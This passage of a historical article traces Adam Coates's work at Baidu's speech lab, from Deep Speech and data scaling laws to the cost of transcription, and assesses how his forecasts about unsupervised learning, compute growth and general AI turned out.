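Baidu's own services had far more users. When the lab announced Deep Speech in December 2014, Baidu already used speech recognition in voice search, navigation and dictation, but VentureBeat described the new system as only a research result. A year later Ian Lane, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a Baidu press release carried by HPCwire that the system was "on its way to being released into production". In January 2016 Coates called the Mandarin version ready for large-scale use.

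The closest thing to confirmation is a remark Coates made to Y Combinator in August 2017. While explaining how much data the best Mandarin systems need, he said Baidu could afford it for "flagship products" such as voice search and maps. This strongly suggests that those services used Deep Speech by then, though he didn't say so outright or give a date.

Outside Baidu, Peel, the maker of a remote-control app, agreed in 2016 to use Deep Speech in its next voice products. The app had more than 150 million users in total, according to NVIDIA, but no traceable figure shows how many of them ever used its voice features.

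## What did Coates expect from more data and computing power, and was he right?

Coates came to expect that more data and computing power would make speech recognition much better, and they did. In May 2014 he doubted that bigger networks would be enough, but three years later he told Kruse that "the answer was scale". By then he also thought the approach was nearing its limits, because people still had to supply the right answers.

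### Many simple features

Coates's interest in scale goes back to his doctoral work on networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. Most researchers in that area were inventing more elaborate learning algorithms. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) used simple existing algorithms and varied the rest of the setup.

Their best results came from K-means, an old method for sorting data into groups. The program cuts patches six pixels square out of unlabelled pictures and sorts them into, say, 1,600 groups. The average patch of each group becomes a *feature*, often a short edge at a particular angle. To describe a new picture, the program slides a window of the same size across it and records how closely each patch resembles each feature. It then adds up each feature's scores within each quarter of the picture, which gives 6,400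 numbers. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled pictures which numbers indicate a cat or a truck.

On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of small pictures, this system got 77.9% right. With 4,000 features it got 79.6%, above the 78.9% that a two-layer network had scored. It also got 97.2% on NORB, a set of pictures of toys, just above a deep network's 97.1%. K-means was fast and needed almost no tuning, so a researcher could use a lot of features.

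Coates and colleagues suggested that the number of features might matter more than the choice of algorithm, but their own results were more mixed. Every algorithm they tried generally did better with more features, but going from 1,600 to 4,000 added only 1.7 points. With 1,600 features, the score fell by 9.3 points to 68.6% if the program recorded only the nearest feature for each patch. Although the method learned features without labels, it worked best when there were many labels, and it scored just 51.5% on STL-10, a test with plenty of unlabelled pictures but only 100 labelled ones of each kind.

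By May 2014 Coates had also seen his 11-billion-parameter network do worse than a smaller one at picking out faces and cats. He told Simonite that a small network had no hope of matching people, but that "it does not seem to be as simple as" making the network much bigger. He could already run networks "larger than we know what to do with". He thought the crucial step would be to combine supervised and unsupervised learning.

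### Speech gives a clearer answer

Coates later told Y Combinator that the lab's speech work began with the hypothesis that what held the field back was "actually just scale". He was looking back after three years, but the team had published a similar view by December 2014. Hannun and colleagues wrote that earlier results with GPU clusters had inspired them to make their system scalable before refining its algorithms. They expected it to keep improving as computing power and datasets grew. Coates co-wrote the paper, so his emphasis seems to have shifted within about seven months of the Simonite interview.

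The first Deep Speech gave them some reason for confidence. Trained on 2,300 hours of published telephone calls, it had a 16.0% error rate on Switchboard, slightly better than the 16.5% Baidu first announced. With only 300 of those hours, it got 25.9% of words wrong, compared with 20.5% for a conventional recogniser. A similar conventional system trained on a separate collection of 2,000 hours still got 19.9% wrong. End-to-end learning therefore needed a lot of data to compete, but it apparently made better use of the extra hours. Some of Deep Speech's gain also came from using slightly larger networks and averaging the output of four of them.

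For noisy speech, the team added 5,000 hours that Baidu had collected from 9,600 people reading aloud. Recording and transcribing thousands of hours in cafeterias and cars would have been impractical, so the researchers mixed noise into clean recordings. They overlaid many short clips from public videos, because the network might have memorised and subtracted the same ten hours of noise if they had repeated it. They also played loud noise through some readers' headphones, because people involuntarily change their voices in noisy places. Adding new noise on every training pass turned about 7,000 hours of transcribed speech into more than 100,000 hours of different audio.

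On noisy recordings, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's service, the best of the four commercial services tested. This was Baidu's own test, and it was small, since Hannun and colleagues scored only the 82 noisy recordings for which all five systems returned an answer. On quiet recordings, Deep Speech and Google's service both had error rates of about 6.6%.

The lab ran a more informative comparison, training one network on the 5,000 hours as recorded and another on the same hours with added noise. On 100 noisy recordings, the first had an error rate of 28.7% and the second 22.6%, while on quiet ones they did about equally well. Both networks had the same number of transcripts, so the improvement came from making the training data more like the test conditions.

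### What ten times the data buys

Deep Speech 2 had 11,940 hours of English to learn from. To measure how much the quantity mattered, Amodei and colleagues trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of different sizes:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, regular test | Word error rate, noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
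| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

They summed up the pattern with the rule that ten times the data cuts the error rate by about 40%, or multiplies it by about 0.6. Since 10^−0.22 is about 0.6, the error rate is roughly proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.22. A relationship of this form is called a *power law*.

Doubling the data then removes only about 14% of the errors. To halve them, the lab would need 2^(1/0.22), or about 23, times as much data. If it started with 12,000 hours, it would need about 276,000 hours, which is more than 31 years of continuous speech.

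The rule fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, where errors fell by 39% on the regular test and 41% on the noisy one. From 120 to 1,200 hours, they had fallen by more than half. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the network stayed the same size while the data grew. In a separate experiment on English speech, a bigger network clearly helped, unlike in the Stanford picture experiment. Raising the number of parameters from 18 million to 100 million cut one type of network's error rate from 10.6% to 7.8%.

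Amodei and colleagues suspected that hours of speech were a crude measure of training data, and that a network would improve more from a thousand hours with new speakers, rooms and microphones than from another thousand like those it already had. They didn't have the records to test this.

In December 2017, three months after news of Coates's departure, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published a much broader study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. It found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. The nine authors included Diamos but not Coates, Ng or Amodei. For each task, the team trained networks on samples that roughly doubled in size and looked for the best network size at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

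For speech, the exponent was −0.299, so ten times the data halves the error. That is far less data than 23 times, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Hestness and colleagues counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, left out the language model that corrects the network's spelling, and let the network grow with the data. For predicting the next word of a text, the exponent was only about −0.066, so ten times the data reduces the measure of error by 14%.

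They also compared Deep Speech 2 with a speech network of quite a different design, and both improved at the same rate as training data increased. In their experiments, a better design lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make it fall faster as data was added. If that holds generally, a clever idea gives a lab a one-time gain, while more data keeps reducing the error until only unavoidable errors remain, such as those caused by wrong transcripts. These findings are far more precise than Coates's remark about scale.

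In a popular analogy, Ng compared deep learning to a rocket, with the network as its engine and the data as its fuel, to explain why data and network size must grow together. A huge engine with little fuel won't reach orbit, and a tiny engine with a lot of fuel can't lift off. In their speech tests, Hestness and colleagues found that a network with 1.7 million parameters was too small to keep improving beyond around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million beyond around 860. The Stanford network with 11 billion parameters may have had the opposite problem, too little data for its size.

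### What Amodei took from Baidu

Dario Amodei, who joined Ng's group in late 2014 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, went further than Coates. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he was new to AI and "just tried the simplest experiments". He saw very consistent improvements when he added layers, trained for longer and used more data. At first he assumed this was true only of speech.

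Amodei thinks the assignment helped. The lab asked him to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a postdoctoral researcher would have needed an idea that looked clever and new. He told Fridman, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), but the table above shows that someone on the team took precise measurements.

Amodei became convinced between 2014 and 2017 that using more data and computing power would work for a very wide range of tasks. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise, in 2019 and 2020, what are now called scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues at SVAIL had already published scaling curves for four fields. SVAIL deserves credit for early evidence, but Amodei's account does not show that the general idea came from Coates.

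In 2017, Coates told Kruse that he and many others had once expected unsupervised learning to drive progress, but that supervised learning had turned out to work perfectly well with enough data and a big enough network. He thought there was "a little bit more room left" in supervised learning, after which researchers would have to return to unsupervised learning.

### The price of transcripts

He worried most about the cost of labelled data. A new product has its own microphone and acoustics, and a new market may bring accents that are missing from the training data. Developers need the speech system to work before the launch, when they have hardly any recordings of people using the product. In 2017 SVAIL's English system used 10,000 to 20,000 hours of audio, and its best Mandarin systems used more. Collecting that much for every device and dialect would have been too expensive.

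Transcription commonly cost a dollar a minute, so 10,000 hours would cost $600,000. The additional 264,000 hours that might halve Deep Speech 2's errors would cost almost $16 million. SVAIL got some of its data more cheaply by hiring people online to read books aloud, which required no transcription because the text already existed. However, people don't talk to their phones the way they read books aloud.

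The lab also salvaged long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An existing network lined up the words with the sound, and software cut the audio at the silences and threw out pieces where the words did not seem to match the sound. For English, this reduced the error rate of the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the pieces.

None of this came close to how people learn. Coates told Kruse that he once showed his two-year-old son how to flip the latch on the back door, and the boy could let himself out from then on. Coates had no idea how to build a robot that could learn this from one demonstration.

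### The forecasts

Coates predicted that progress in unsupervised learning would be the "huge watershed". In 2016 he told Emerj that nobody knew when it would come, but by May 2017 he hoped for a breakthrough within a couple of years. He mentioned adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another tries to spot them, though he saw no clear path from them to a solution.

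The breakthrough came at about the time Coates had hoped, but through a different method. OpenAI's GPT-1, published in 2018, learned to predict the next word in ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 convinced him because it could do many other tasks after a little further training.

Something similar happened in speech recognition. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook trained a network on 53,000 hours of audio without transcripts, and then on ten minutes of transcribed speech. With the help of a language model, it got 4.8% of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks. Deep Speech 2 had got 5.3% wrong on the same test after training on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech. The untranscribed audio also came from audiobooks, which made the task easier, but the result is very close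 to what Coates had asked for, and this was his best forecast. It also fits Amodei's view, because learning without labels made it possible to use far more data.

His forecast for speech recognition is harder to judge. In August 2017 he told Y Combinator there was "a chance that over the next few years" people would regard it as a solved problem. Deep Speech 2 had already beaten paid transcribers on three of four tests of read speech, but in real background noise its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.8% for the transcribers. Coates listed other kinds of speech that systems still handled badly, including people talking over each other, voices from across a room and long lectures.

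Five years later, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's Whisper system, which got 2.7% of words wrong on clear audiobooks but 36.4% on meetings recorded with a single distant microphone. By then, transcribing one person speaking clearly was close to solved, but transcribing a roomful of people was not. Coates spoke only of a chance, and of what people would "regard" as solved, so neither result proves him right or wrong.

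Whisper counts against his remark that supervised learning had only a little room left. It learned from 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, 57 times as much as Deep Speech 2 used for English. Many of those transcripts were imperfect, but OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to type them. Coates was right that careful labelling was too expensive to continue at that rate, but he underestimated how much a model could learn from rougher labels.

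He also told Kruse that deep learning could run 100 to 1,000 times as fast in a few years, because chips would improve and companies would buy more of them. Amodei told Fridman in late 2024 that researchers around 2017 could train their models on one to eight GPUs, and that training now took tens of thousands. The number of chips had therefore grown more than a thousandfold, and each chip was also faster. Coates named neither a starting point nor a year, so his timing can't be checked, but his estimate of the increase was about right or even too low. Much of the increase came from companies spending more on chips, which he had included in his estimate.

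He was more sceptical about general AI. He told Emerj in 2016 that people who worked with deep learning every day could see that "we just don't have the pieces" to build it. He said that cars kept improving too, but nobody worried that the latest Tesla would turn into a fighting robot.

As a description of 2016 this was reasonable. Researchers at Google did not publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models, until the following year. Amodei told Patel that recurrent networks of the kind SVAIL used might have improved at a different rate, because they cannot look far back in a text. But the comparison with cars made general AI sound remote, which now looks wrong, although Coates gave no date. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to starting on PhD-level and professional work, and had gone further in programming.

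When Y Combinator asked how people should prepare for faked voices, Coates called this "a social question" and said that people would have to think critically. Readers already know that the name on an article doesn't prove who wrote it, and he expected them to develop similar habits with sound and video. He also wanted to keep the benefits in mind, since speech interfaces help people who have trouble typing, including his mother.

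More specifically, he expected that a system that had learned a thousand voices would need very little data to copy the next one. Arik, Chen and colleagues at Baidu showed this within six months, in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). His social forecast is too vague to score, because he didn't say how much harm the fakes would do or how long people would take to adapt. The comparison with articles is also weaker than it sounds, because a familiar voice on the telephone used to prove who was calling. A sceptical listener now needs some other proof, such as calling back on a known number.
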